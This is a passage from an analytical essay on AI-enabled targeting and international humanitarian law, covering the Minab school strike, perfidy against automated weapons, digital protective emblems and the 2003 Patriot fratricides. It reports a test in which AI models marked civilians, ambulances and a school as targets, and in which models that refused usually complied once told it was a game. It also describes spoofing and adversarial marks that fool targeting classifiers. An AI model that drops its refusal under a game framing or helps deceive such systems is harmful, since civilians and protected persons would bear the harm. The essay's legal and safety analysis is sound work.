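Counts of the dead differ. Iranian officials say the strike killed more than 175 children and teachers (Stewart and Zengerle, 2026). *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) gives at least 157 dead, including 120 schoolchildren and at least 26 staff. In September, a Bloomberg investigation put the number of children killed at 123 or more, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026).

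According to the preliminary findings, which The New York Times reported in March, outdated data led to the strike. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) explains that the Defense Intelligence Agency's records still labelled the school as a military target, and that US forces apparently did not check the label well enough against newer images. The building stood next to a Revolutionary Guards complex but was physically separate from it, and journalists identified it as a school from public sources. Human Rights Watch argued that using such old intelligence showed that US forces had failed to take all feasible precautions.

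In May, a US commander said instead that the school was on an active cruise missile base. If so, Iran would need to explain why it taught children there. But that would not show that Iran had hidden the pupils or put them there as shields, and none of the reported findings identifies enemy deception as a cause.

A former intelligence analyst, whose account Woodcock and Dorsey summarise, alleges that staff repeatedly warned their superiors about neglected target records, possibly years before the strike. Internal rules required staff to review fully developed targets every three to five years, but many records went unreviewed for longer. Colleagues had reportedly questioned the school's classification in particular.

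An outdated label has the same effect as hidden civilians on a weapon with a ten-death limit. If the database lists a building as barracks, the weapon's estimate of civilian deaths is zero and it fires. The attackers at Minab needed to look at a recent picture, whereas those at al-Jadida needed a way to see into a house or a reason to doubt their assumptions about who was inside. Software could help by blocking attacks on any site whose record is older than a set age, although a building can become a school well within three years.

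AI's role is still disputed. According to Völkerrechtsblog, the preliminary inquiry attributed the mistake to human error and denied that technology had caused it. US forces were using the Maven Smart System, which sorts intelligence, helps analysts find targets and reportedly included language models such as Claude and Grok. In the Bloomberg investigation, officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review listed overreliance on AI among the contributing factors, along with flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staffing cuts. The title of Erfan's article therefore overstates what the officials said. Woodcock and Dorsey argue that AI fed the false information into decisions at great speed and left people fewer chances to catch it, though it did not necessarily create that information.

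Reports of that speed vary. Völkerrechtsblog gives nearly 2,000 targets in the first four days, while Woodcock and Dorsey cite about 5,000 in 96 hours, or one every 69 seconds. Checking was possible even at the higher rate. Two hours of human work on each target would have taken 10,000 hours, which would have required about 104 people on duty at any time over the four days. The work could also have begun months before the war. Speed is therefore a poor excuse for a mistake about a fixed building that had long been a school.

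The public cannot yet test these explanations. Investigators reportedly submitted their report in April (Egypt Independent, 2026), but members of Congress were still demanding the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). Five months after the strike, the Pentagon had not accepted responsibility (Airwars, *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*, 2026).

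By then, President Trump had publicly blamed Iran, much as Townsend had suspected Islamic State of gathering the civilians in Mosul. An attacker has an interest in blaming the other side. To check such explanations, investigators would need a record of how many civilians the attackers expected, how old their information was, and who had verified it.

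## A false medical convoy: imitating protected status

An opponent can exploit its enemy's respect for medical sites and vehicles by sheltering behind a real hospital or by making its weapons look like ambulances. In June 2026, the lawyers Samuel White, Jonathan Kwik and Dora Velenczei published a hypothetical case of such a disguise with the Lieber Institute, in which the opponent deceives only machines.

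At dusk, an automated surveillance system detects a convoy on a contested highway. The vehicles transmit recognised humanitarian codes, move like an evacuation convoy, and have digital signatures that match a registry of protected vehicles. The system classifies the convoy as medical and recommends holding fire. A second system, which controls the weapons, accepts the recommendation. Minutes later, the convoy launches loitering munitions at the unprepared defenders and causes casualties. The vehicles were uncrewed carriers that the opponent had sent to get as far forward as possible before attacking.

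Soldiers who drive up in a false ambulance, trick a sentry and open fire clearly commit perfidy, but the false convoy did not deceive a human sentry.

### The elements of Article 37

Article 37 of Additional Protocol I forbids killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy. It defines perfidy as acts "inviting the confidence of an adversary" in order to make him believe that the law entitles him to protection, or obliges him to grant it, with the intent to betray that confidence. Its examples include pretending to surrender, to be wounded or to be a civilian. The elements apply to the convoy as follows:

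| Element | In the convoy case | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| An act that invites confidence | The vehicles send medical signals | Whether every signal carries a legal meaning |
| The confidence of an adversary | Two automated systems process the signals | Whether software can stand in for the adversary |
| A belief that the law requires protection | The software labels the convoy "medical" and withholds fire | Whether a label is a belief |
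| Intent to betray the confidence | The opponent planned the attack before the convoy set out | How to prove it |
| Death, injury or capture as a result | The munitions hit the defenders | None, if people were among the victims |

If the munitions had destroyed only uncrewed vehicles, the opponent would not have broken the ban on killing by perfidy, because machines cannot be killed or injured. Some lawyers call such deceptions "permissible perfidy", although other rules may still forbid them. The United States and Israel, which are not parties to the protocol, dispute which harms the ban covers. US policy, for example, leaves out capture.

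### The case for requiring a human victim of the deception

Sean Price, a US Marine Corps lawyer, argues in *Perfidy in Cyberspace* (2020) that perfidy requires a deceived human. He starts from a case that divided the experts behind the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an influential restatement of the law on cyber operations. An enemy sends malicious software to an official's internet-connected pacemaker, which accepts it as a genuine update from the manufacturer. The enemy then makes the pacemaker malfunction, killing the official. Most of the experts considered this perfidy, but a minority disagreed because confidence "presupposes human involvement".

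Price sides with the minority, mainly because of the wording. An adversary is a person or a group of people, and computers have no beliefs. The US rule for military commissions and the International Criminal Court's definition of the crime both refer to the confidence or belief of "one or more persons". The deceived person need not be the one who dies. If a unit offers by email to surrender and then ambushes the soldiers who come to accept, it commits perfidy even if those soldiers never heard of the email, provided someone on their side believed the offer.

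Price also thinks the law should stay this way. Software accepts whatever meets its programmed conditions, so it makes no sense to ask whether it trusted the sender. If the law depended on that question, designers could make their programs record that they had accepted an update "due to civilian, non-combatant status", although nothing in the process would have changed. Price compares military software to passwords, which an enemy may lawfully use because each side is responsible for guarding its own.

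These arguments fit the pacemaker better than the convoy. A pacemaker has no rule about legal protection, whereas the weapon system in the convoy case has a category for medical vehicles only because the law protects them, and it holds fire for that reason. The comparison with passwords also fails, because the enemy has to be able to read an ambulance's signal. The signal is like a flag in this respect, and Price accepts that flags need more protection than passwords because flags cannot work in secret.

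Price admits that the human reading can look arbitrary. If the pacemaker asks its owner to approve the update, the owner is deceived and the attack is perfidy. The attack is not perfidy if the pacemaker installs updates automatically, even if the enemy first switched it from manual to automatic approval. On the same reading, an opponent who sends a false medical convoy commits perfidy if an operator sees the label "medical" and agrees to hold fire, but not if the software decides alone. The opponent could therefore escape the ban by disabling the operator's screen before sending the convoy.

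Kwik also preferred the human reading in 2024, arguing that machines only execute their programming and cannot be fooled. He thought perfidy would be easier to establish if an operator cancelled a strike, or if the opponent deliberately caused the system to apply a protected label such as "civilian" rather than any wrong label. Velenczei's *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems* (2025) likewise concluded that an autonomous system's capacity to be deceived in the legal sense was "highly limited, if not impossible".

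### The case for looking at what the software does

A year later, Kwik and Velenczei joined White in arguing the opposite. Their test is what the signal induced the system to do. If the software labels a vehicle as protected and therefore suppresses an otherwise lawful attack, it has in effect relied on the signal. They reason that the ban exists to keep protective signals reliable enough for enemies to act on, and that it matters little to this purpose whether a sentry or a computer reads the signal.

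The false convoy meets all four conditions in their definition of perfidy between machines. The opponent imitates a sign of protected status, designs the imitation to exploit how the enemy's system recognises such signs, causes the system to comply with the law, and exploits that compliance to harm people.

The intent must belong to the people who design or direct the deceiving system, which excludes tactics that software discovers by itself. Suppose a fleet of uncrewed vehicles learns in simulation that driving slowly along hospital routes reduces losses, and nobody notices. The vehicles would imitate ambulances without anyone having planned it. If the commanders found out and kept using the tactic for attacks, they would find it much harder to deny intent. White and colleagues leave open how the law should treat operators who were merely reckless, and they expect states to blame unforeseen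 learning for deceptions those states had designed.

The functional reading serves the ban's purpose better, but the human reading is closer to its wording. Wording matters especially in a criminal trial because courts generally interpret crimes narrowly. A court might therefore find that a state had violated Article 37 but acquit the officer who sent the convoy.

One can also find a deceived human without attributing beliefs to software. Somebody on the defending side decided in advance that the weapons should hold fire for medical vehicles, and trusted the enemy not to abuse this. The enemy betrayed that trust by sending the convoy, even if the person was asleep when it arrived. In 2024 Kwik considered a similar idea, that the system extends its deployer's will, but preferred the human reading. The joint article does adopt the similar idea, and treats automated processes as extensions of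 the human decisions they replace.

Weapons with no human operator to deceive may already have killed people. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes an unconfirmed report that Ukrainian forces tested drones with a "Terminator mode" near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, and that the drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight.

### When the choice of reading matters

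Besides prohibiting perfidy, the law bans improper use of the red cross and other recognised emblems. This ban is absolute and applies even if no human is deceived and no one dies. An opponent therefore violates it as soon as they send out an uncrewed carrier with a false red cross on its roof.

The two readings therefore give different results mainly when the opponent imitates protection without using a recognised sign. The convoy's route and speed are not emblems, but its registry entry is harder to classify. On a similar question, the Tallinn experts could not agree whether sending an email from a false "@icrc.org" address misuses the emblem if the email contains no red cross.

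An opponent could also transmit what people would hear as random noise but the enemy's classifier would label "medical convoy". White and colleagues consider this perfidy under existing law if the opponent uses it to attack people. Price disagrees, but he does not want such tricks to remain lawful. He discusses stickers that a weapon identifies as a red cross but people cannot see, and suggests extending the ban on misusing emblems to cover them. Both approaches would outlaw the same conduct, but Price's depends on states agreeing to a new rule.

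### The compliance paradox

White and colleagues use the term "compliance paradox" for the advantage an opponent gains when a weapon reliably follows its rules for holding fire. They warn that if the law allowed opponents to copy protective signs, states would have a strong incentive to make their systems ignore such signs.

To test the claim, suppose that 200 real medical convoys and 10 false ones approach a defended line in a month, and that the system cannot tell them apart. The deployer can only choose how often the system respects the signals.

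| Share of medical signals respected | Real convoys attacked | False convoys that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 10 |
| 90% | 20 | 9 |
| 50% | 100 | 5 |

At any setting below 100%, the deployer attacks 20 real convoys for every false one it stops. Now suppose that a successful false convoy is worth 10 points to the opponent and a destroyed one costs it 4. If the system respects a share *s* of the signals, the opponent's average gain from each false convoy is

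10*s* − 4(1 − *s*) = 14*s* − 4

The opponent gains 10 points when the system respects every signal and 3 points when it respects half. The gain reaches zero only when *s* falls to about 0.29, so the deployer would have to attack more than 70% of all medical convoys to remove the opponent's incentive. The paradox describes that incentive correctly, but ignoring the signs is a terrible and unlawful remedy.

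It is better to limit what a false convoy can achieve. The law forbids attacking a medical convoy, but it does not require the defenders to stop watching it. They can track the vehicles, warn the troops ahead and inspect the convoy at a checkpoint, as long as they do not obstruct the care of patients. In the invented case, the defenders were unprepared because they had apparently lost all interest in the convoy once it was labelled "medical". A checkpoint far from the front would not stop long-range munitions, but it would prevent the deep approach that the opponent's plan depended on.

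Human soldiers who respect the red cross face the same danger, and the emblem has survived more than 160 years of misuse. Armies have a reason to preserve it because their own wounded depend on it. Automation may weaken this restraint. A side that sends mostly machines has fewer wounded to protect, and once its engineers find a signal that deceives the opponent's weapons, they can install it on every vehicle without needing people willing to take part each time, as human perfidy does.

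Recognising the convoy as perfidy would remove the excuse that such tricks are lawful, but it would not stop an opponent willing to break the law. The deployer would still need to discover the deception and prove who was responsible.

### Surrendering to a machine

The same problem arises when a single soldier raises his hands to surrender. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* opens with a Russian prisoner's account of seeing only drones on the battlefield until he surrendered. If a drone selects its own targets, no person is watching, so its software has to recognise the surrender.

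*A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2023), an early draft from the German armed forces' university in Hamburg, proposes training software on drone footage to judge a person's condition from posture. The software would have to distinguish wounded and surrendering soldiers from those lying in ambush. Either may be motionless on the ground, and reaching for a bandage can look like reaching for a grenade.

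An opponent can exploit a weapon that holds fire when a target's status is in doubt. Velenczei cites a scenario by William Boothby in which a weapon holds fire when it detects a white flag, and an enemy abuses this to attack personnel. The legal dispute is the same as for the convoy, but misusing a white flag is unlawful on any reading of the law because the flag is itself a recognised sign.

The danger of a false surrender depends on who is near the weapon. If a soldier pretends to surrender to a lone drone and then shoots it down, the deployer loses a machine. The deployer can accept many such losses before it has good reason to fire on people with raised hands. If the drone is guarding a trench, the same trick can get soldiers killed, but the drone can still hold fire while it keeps the person in view and warns the soldiers behind it. A person who resumes fighting or tries to escape loses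 the protection of surrender, so the first decision to hold fire does not have to be final.

A drone also has no obvious way to take a prisoner. It might lead the person towards its own side's lines, but if it flies off, the next drone has to recognise the surrender again.

### Can targeting software recognise an ambulance?

The compliance paradox depends on targeting software reliably recognising protected status. According to a December 2025 paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, developers have designed some military systems to pause an attack when they identify the symbols on humanitarian sites. But the Pentagon does not specifically require its targeting software to recognise aid workers, as Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* pointed out in April 2026.

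According to the article, protective emblems may be missing from military training data, or the software may treat them as background. Aid convoys also resemble military ones because they travel in groups, sometimes use armoured vehicles, rely on a lot of radio equipment and keep in contact with armed forces. Many display an organisation's own logo instead of a red cross. In April 2024, Israeli forces struck a visibly marked convoy of the charity World Central Kitchen.

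Just Security proposes pass-or-fail tests that a system fails if it recommends a strike when a protected emblem is present. Before deployment, commanders would also certify that the system had passed checks for the aid groups and civilian conditions in their area. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would set up a working group on training data and standards.

Such tests would be useful, but a system that holds fire on all 100 test images could still have a true failure rate of 3%, because a system that bad would pass about one such test in 20. Ruling out a failure rate of 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 images. The images would also have to include emblems that are dirty, partly hidden or seen from a steep angle. Even a perfect score would not protect the deployer from a false convoy, because a false red cross looks the same as a real one. The article responds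 that an enemy's violations do not release the attacker from its own duties, which is legally correct but does not help the defenders identify the false convoy.

A painted emblem is useless against a weapon that cannot detect it. *A next-generation protective emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the Hamburg proposal, shows two British armoured vehicles of the same type, one for engineers and one for medics, that only small emblems distinguish. The article also describes the SMArt 155, an artillery shell that searches for targets by itself. It checks an object's shape, material and temperature, and attacks if two of the three match. An armoured ambulance could match all three even with an emblem painted on it.

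In a test reported in Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (November 2026), general-purpose AI models often marked ambulances as targets, along with civilians and surrendering or incapacitated soldiers. The testers built a computer scene of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with soldiers, civilians, journalists, ambulances and medics. They saved pictures from almost 200 camera positions and asked commercial models that can interpret images to mark targets for three kinds of drone.

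EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026) adds that the test covered 14 models from eight developers. According to a passage quoted in *You Can Trick Claude Into Drone Striking Civilians and Wounded Soldiers* (Wilkins, 2026), some models, including Claude Opus 5.5, marked at least one target 71% of the time. That figure covers targets of every kind, not only ambulances. Models that refused the task usually complied when told they were playing a game.

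Another part of the test used real satellite pictures of Minab, taken before the strike on the school. Results differed widely between models. Without any mention of a game, Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69% of 32 trials, while three OpenAI models never did.

In a third exercise, models surveyed a battlefield and reported whether people were visible. When they reported people, strikes followed, and most models continued the task after seeing pictures of the casualties.

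Vals AI did not ask the models to order strikes, and it did not measure how accurately they would choose targets in a real weapon or whether they complied with the law of war. The models are too slow and need too much computing power to guide a drone in flight, but a deployer could use them to label large amounts of footage for training a smaller program. If the labels mark ambulances as targets, the smaller program will learn to do the same, even if no opponent has poisoned the data.

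A model might mark an ambulance as a target because it failed to detect the emblem, or because it recognised the vehicle and marked it anyway. Training on more pictures of emblems could help with the first fault, but fixing the second requires training the model to refuse such targets. An opponent could not rely on a false red cross to stop software with either fault, so for such software, attacks on real ambulances are a more immediate danger than false convoys.

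### Weapons that can only hold fire

Scholz and Galliott's *AI in Weapons* (2018) proposes "minimally-just" AI, software that could stop an attack but never start one. People would choose the target in the usual way, and the weapon would abort if it unexpectedly detected a protected symbol, a protected site or a sign of surrender there. The system would need only a short list of things it must not hit, whereas Arkin's ethical governor also has to assess whether an attack is permissible and proportionate.

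The design limits the harm a mistake can do. If the software detects a red cross that isn't there, the deployer loses a chance to attack. If it misses a real one, the attack goes ahead as it would have without the software. The software adds no new attacks, although people might check targets less carefully if they expect the weapon to catch their errors.

Scholz and Galliott accept that fighters may display a false red cross to save themselves. They reply that the deployer can check suspicious sites with the Red Cross and use surveillance to look for emblems that suddenly appear. They add that the weapon responds only to emblems the planners did not expect, so a red cross already established as false will not stop it. Every decision goes into a log for later review.

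This reply works best for buildings, because there is time to ask about them. A false convoy may need only a few minutes. Its emblem would be unexpected, so the weapon would hold fire, and the log would help investigators only after the attack. The exception for expected emblems is also risky, because if planners wrongly conclude that a real hospital is a disguised command post, the weapon will ignore the red cross on its roof.

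An opponent might also paint a red cross that only software can detect, or hide a real one from the software under marks that resemble weathering. Scholz and Galliott cite conflicting experiments on road signs. In one, such marks made a classifier identify every stop sign as a speed limit sign. Another team tested similar signs with software that first locates the sign in the picture, and that software recognised all of them. Scholz and Galliott want to publish the code and training pictures so that every country can use and improve them. This would help poorer states, but it would also give an opponent detailed access, which makes it much easier to design patterns that fool the software.

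### Emblems for radar and infrared

Additional Protocol I already allows emblems that show up in infrared, and some medical ships and aircraft identify themselves by light and radio signals. Hinck and colleagues want to extend such identification to the sensors that autonomous weapons use. Their precedents include the transponders that ships use to broadcast their identity and the coded radio systems that armed forces use to recognise their own aircraft.

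The main advantage of radio and radar signals over painted signs is their range. By rough estimates, a weapon can recognise a painted sign from about 100 metres, read some radio tags from up to 2 kilometres, and receive certain radar signals from about 100 kilometres. A drone diving at 200 kilometres an hour covers 100 metres in less than two seconds, but takes 36 seconds to cover 2 kilometres, which is enough time to check a signal and turn away.

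In the 2023 draft's procedure for hospitals, the hospital transmits a radar signal, which an approaching weapon uses with its own satellite position to calculate where the hospital is. The weapon then checks a database for a protected facility registered there. If it finds one, it sends a radio query to a tag at the hospital, waits for the reply and leaves the area. Several independent signals are harder to fake than one, but all of them have to work. Jamming could cut off access to the database, and spoofing could make the weapon look up the wrong place. Under the draft, the weapon would refer unclear cases to a human, but the same jamming may also block that link.

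Vehicles and people on the move are harder to mark. The draft calls radar transmitters unsuitable for mobile medics and wounded soldiers, and suggests putting radio tags on all portable weapons instead, so that autonomous weapons would spare anyone without a tag. Every state and manufacturer would have to take part, and an opponent could make its soldiers immune by removing the tags from their weapons, which would make a false medical convoy much easier to carry out.

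Hinck and colleagues recognise that an emblem that automatically stops a weapon invites more abuse than a painted one. Misuse would also be harder to expose, because a journalist can photograph a red cross on an ammunition truck but not a radio signal, and the drone's operators may never learn that the signal stopped an attack. An opponent could also jam a real hospital's signal, or whoever deploys the weapon could switch off the recognition software and blame a fault.

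### What a digital signature can prove

Digital signatures, which already protect Galileo's navigation messages, are also the usual defence against forged emblems. An authority vouches for an emblem by signing a certificate, like those that web browsers check. The certificate contains a public key for checking the messages that the emblem's transmitter signs with a matching secret key. The authority can revoke the certificate if somebody misuses the emblem. A common type of certificate takes up one to two kilobytes, but a simple radio tag holds about one kilobyte, so engineers would have to shorten the certificate for some uses.

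The ICRC is developing a digital emblem for computers and data, not vehicles. D'Cunha and Vignati (2026), in *IHL's lighthouse navigating towards a digital emblem*, explain that it would show hackers that a hospital's computer system, for example, has special legal protection. Like a painted red cross, it would not physically block an attack. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, began work on digital emblems in July 2025. States would still have to incorporate the result into the law.

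Whiteflag, an older open standard, covers more than computers. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) describes how it could send protective signs through beacons or transponders in cars, using a blockchain, a shared record that is difficult to alter. Aid organisations could encrypt these messages so that hostile forces cannot use them to find an ambulance, but a weapon whose owner cannot read the messages could still mistake the ambulance for a target.

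A valid signature proves that someone with the right key produced the message and that nobody altered it. It does not prove that the transmitter is on the vehicle in view, or that the vehicle carries patients. How well it would expose the false convoy depends on how the opponent obtained the signal:

| Source of the false signal | Would checking the signature expose it? |
|---|---|
| The opponent invented a code | Yes |
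| It recorded a real ambulance's signal and replayed it | Only if the message contains the time or answers a fresh question |
| It relayed the live signal of a real ambulance elsewhere | Only if the weapon also checks where the signal comes from |
| It took the transmitter from a captured ambulance | Only after the authority has revoked the certificate and the weapon has received the update |
| Its own medical authority issued the certificate | No |

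Digital emblems for computers have similar gaps. *Oblivious Digital Tokens* (2025) points out that a dishonest user could copy an emblem stored in a file to unprotected devices, or route those devices' traffic through one that has a genuine emblem. It proposes an emblem that the device generates afresh to prove its status.

Sending the transmitter a new query each time would defeat simple recordings, but the query would reveal that a weapon is approaching. The ICRC wants anyone to be able to inspect its digital emblem without alerting the owner, because a force that reveals itself by checking may choose not to check. If vehicle emblems had to meet the same condition, a weapon could only listen, and it would be harder to rule out a relayed signal.

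The other difficulty is whom to trust to authorise the emblem's use. Hinck and colleagues favour a central, neutral authority such as the ICRC. D'Cunha and Vignati write that the ICRC does not want any international body to control or authorise individual uses of its digital emblem. As with the painted emblem, each user's competent authority would decide. For an army's ambulances, that authority belongs to one of the warring sides, so a weapon would have to rely on the enemy's authorisation to identify a convoy as medical.

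Even so, the enemy's signature would be valuable evidence, because it would link a signed convoy that opened fire to the authority that issued the certificate. The opponent could say that someone stole the key, but it would have to explain why it had not revoked the certificate. This would partly solve the problem of proof that White and colleagues describe, and would make a state more reluctant to certify a false ambulance.

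A weapon should hold fire when it receives a valid signature, and people should keep watching the vehicle. The weapon must not treat a missing or invalid signature as permission to attack. A real ambulance may have a broken transmitter or an expired certificate, and most civilians will never carry a transmitter, but their legal protection does not depend on a signal.

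## The Patriot errors of 2003: relying on automated fire control that can be misled

In March 2003, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado whose identification equipment had failed, treating the missing signal as a sign of hostility. A weapon that made the same mistake could attack an ambulance with a broken transmitter. Early in April, Patriots in central Iraq shot down a US Navy F/A-18. Three airmen died in the two incidents. No enemy had deceived the batteries, so the inquiries show how operators rely on automated judgement before an opponent starts to exploit it.

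### The Tornado and the missing reply

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait at night and had just begun to descend. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force's inquiry, reports that a symbol on their radar screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, was coming directly towards them. Their equipment sent an electronic identification query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

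The software recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of a reply to an identification signal. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered the many types available worldwide, not just the known threat from Iraq, and were so broad that a jet descending towards its base met them.

The Tornado should have replied in Mode 4, an encrypted code. The inquiry concluded that the aircraft's equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, but the battery did not have the Mode 1 codes loaded. A power failure might also have prevented a Mode 1 reply.

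The crew had little other information. Their battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the software would have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder. The British inquiry listed the transponder as only one of eight contributory factors, which is more useful to weapon designers, since transponders will sometimes fail. This failure was fatal because the software treated the lack of a reply as evidence of an attack and the crew had no independent way to check that conclusion.

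### Three wrong judgements that agreed

After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any missile was fired. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes this arrangement. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist, had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years and, after the shootdowns, led the Army's internal efforts to improve its operators' vigilance.

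On 2 April, two F/A-18s were returning to their aircraft carrier after bombing Baghdad. A Patriot battery reported one of them to its command centre as an Iraqi missile, and the centre marked the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front also reported a missile and concluded that the missile was aimed at the battery itself. According to Central Command's findings, quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the operators grew "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".

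CNA (2018), a research centre that analyses operations for the US Navy, gives another account. The three versions differ on how the launch came about:

| | The Washington Post, on Central Command's findings | CNA | Hawley |
|---|---|---|---|
| What went wrong on the screen | Two batteries and the command centre took the jet for a missile | The system classified the leading jet as a ballistic missile | Radar interference produced a false missile track where there was no missile |
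| What started the launch | The command centre ordered two missiles launched | An operator switched the batteries to operate mode, and the system fired seconds later | An officer ordered the launchers to ready, and the first one available fired automatically |

CNA and Hawley agree on the most important detail, that an order to get ready worked as an order to fire. Commanders had added a human step, but Hawley writes that the officer taking it either did not know that it was the decision to shoot or forgot this under pressure. In Hawley's version, the interceptor then used its own seeker to look for a missile, found none, and hit the jet instead.

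The agreement between the batteries was weaker evidence than it seemed. Suppose each battery has a 1% chance of mistaking a particular jet for a missile. If their errors are independent, both will make the mistake once in 10,000 cases. If the second battery repeats the first one's error 90% of the time, because it has the same radar and software, both will make it 90 times in 10,000. A radar aircraft had correctly tracked the F/A-18s as friendly, but Patriot did not match its own tracks to that information. According to CNA, the operator had not been monitoring the available data and did not examine the track before giving the order.

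An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, which Hawley considered unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command took no disciplinary action. The Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, barred the batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get approval, and Hawley says it was luck that no more came. An opponent who could provoke two such errors might get the same result, removing most of a missile defence without destroying any launchers. That would achieve the easiest of the aims Kwik describes, which is to make a deployer lose faith in its weapon.

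### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in the same war a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The board counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success.

But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in those 30 days, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. With some 60 Patriot units deployed, Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. At two million observations, an error rate of one in a million would be enough to produce both shootdowns.

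The same software can therefore be reliable in one war and dangerous in another. Suppose that it recognises 99% of missiles and mistakes one friendly flight in 20,000 for a missile. With 9 missiles and 41,000 flights, it flags about 9 missiles and 2 aircraft, so 18% of its alarms are false. If the enemy launches 900 missiles, the software flags 891 missiles and the same 2 aircraft, so only 0.2% of its alarms are false. The board noted that Patriot's largely automatic operation was needed against a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to the war in Iraq.

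The average also combines different kinds of alarm. The board's public summary mentions no real anti-radiation missile among Patriot's engagements. Operators may therefore have had much less reason to trust an anti-radiation missile alarm, the type that preceded the Tornado's loss, than a ballistic missile alarm, although both appeared on the same screen.

The board wanted the Pentagon to repair Mode 4, which had performed poorly in many exercises before the war, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It also called for safe corridors for returning aircraft and better sharing of tracks between Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and warships. For Patriot itself, it recommended more operator oversight and control of major actions, which would require new software, displays and training.

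### Training people to trust the screen

Patriot's designers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a system built to intercept ballistic missiles in a nuclear war. Near-autonomous operation made sense for that job, because the computer had to act faster than people could and a few errors would hardly have mattered. Patriot worked lower in the sky, among friendly aircraft. When the Army fielded it in 1984, official guidance was against using the automatic mode.

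According to Hawley, using the automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 left the Army overconfident in it, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. Hawley warned about automation in an unpublished 1992 paper, but the Army then used less experienced crews and trained them less. Because he had predicted an accident, Hawley has an interest in explaining it this way. But the British inquiry independently found that instructors taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and paid too little attention to recognising false alarms. The Defense Science Board also found that crews learned to trust the software.

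Psychologists call this kind of excessive reliance automation misuse. Even diligent operators can fall into it, because people are poor at watching for an event that almost never happens, and a system that has been right for months gives them little reason to keep checking. An Army general described the Patriot operator's job to Hawley as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". When something does go wrong, operators need time to understand the situation before they can intervene.

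The Army later trained crews to question the system's classifications and added oversight of decisions to fire. Hawley reported in 2017 that training was still not much longer and that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. An opponent has every reason to create such unscripted events.

### Forty alerts an hour, then two hundred

An operator with nothing to do loses concentration, but one with too much to do cannot check each alert properly. The number of operators needed is

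*N* = *a* × *m* / 60

where *a* is the number of alerts an hour and *m* is the number of minutes each check takes. At 40 alerts an hour and three minutes each, the work fills 120 minutes and needs two operators. At 200 alerts an hour, it fills 600 minutes and needs ten.

These are minimum figures, because they leave nobody free when several alerts arrive together. If alerts arrive at random and the checks vary in length, the queue for two fully occupied operators will keep growing. With three operators, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 80 seconds before a check begins, and 44% of alerts have to wait.

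If an opponent's decoys raise the rate from 40 to 200 alerts an hour and the deployer still has two operators, they can either spend only 36 seconds on each alert or check 40 properly and leave 160 to a default rule. Under that rule, the weapon either ignores the 160, and real targets escape, or attacks them with no human check. If only 27% of alerts are real, as in the earlier example with decoys, the operators spend about 11 minutes checking alerts for every real target they find.

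More staff would not have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot crew had only one alarm to consider. They had one minute to respond, so even a single three-minute check would have taken too long.

### What each safeguard stops

Deployers can combine several safeguards, which differ in what they cost when a missile is seconds away:

| Safeguard | What it can stop | What gets past it | Cost when missiles arrive in seconds |
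|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sensors | An error or deception that affects only one kind of sensor | Faults the sensors share, or good data that never reaches the weapon | Little if the sensors are already linked, but conflicting readings take time to resolve |
| Limits of area and time | Shots in places or periods where friendly aircraft or civilians are likely | Errors inside the limits, or a false position | No delay, but a real missile may come through the excluded area |
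| Holding fire by default | Attacks on weak or conflicting evidence | Errors that look certain | Some real missiles get through |
| Human confirmation | Errors that a person can recognise from other information | Errors the person sees only through the same software | Most or all of the time available |
| Testing by hostile teams | Weaknesses the testers think of | New tricks and very rare faults | None at that moment, because the testing comes earlier |

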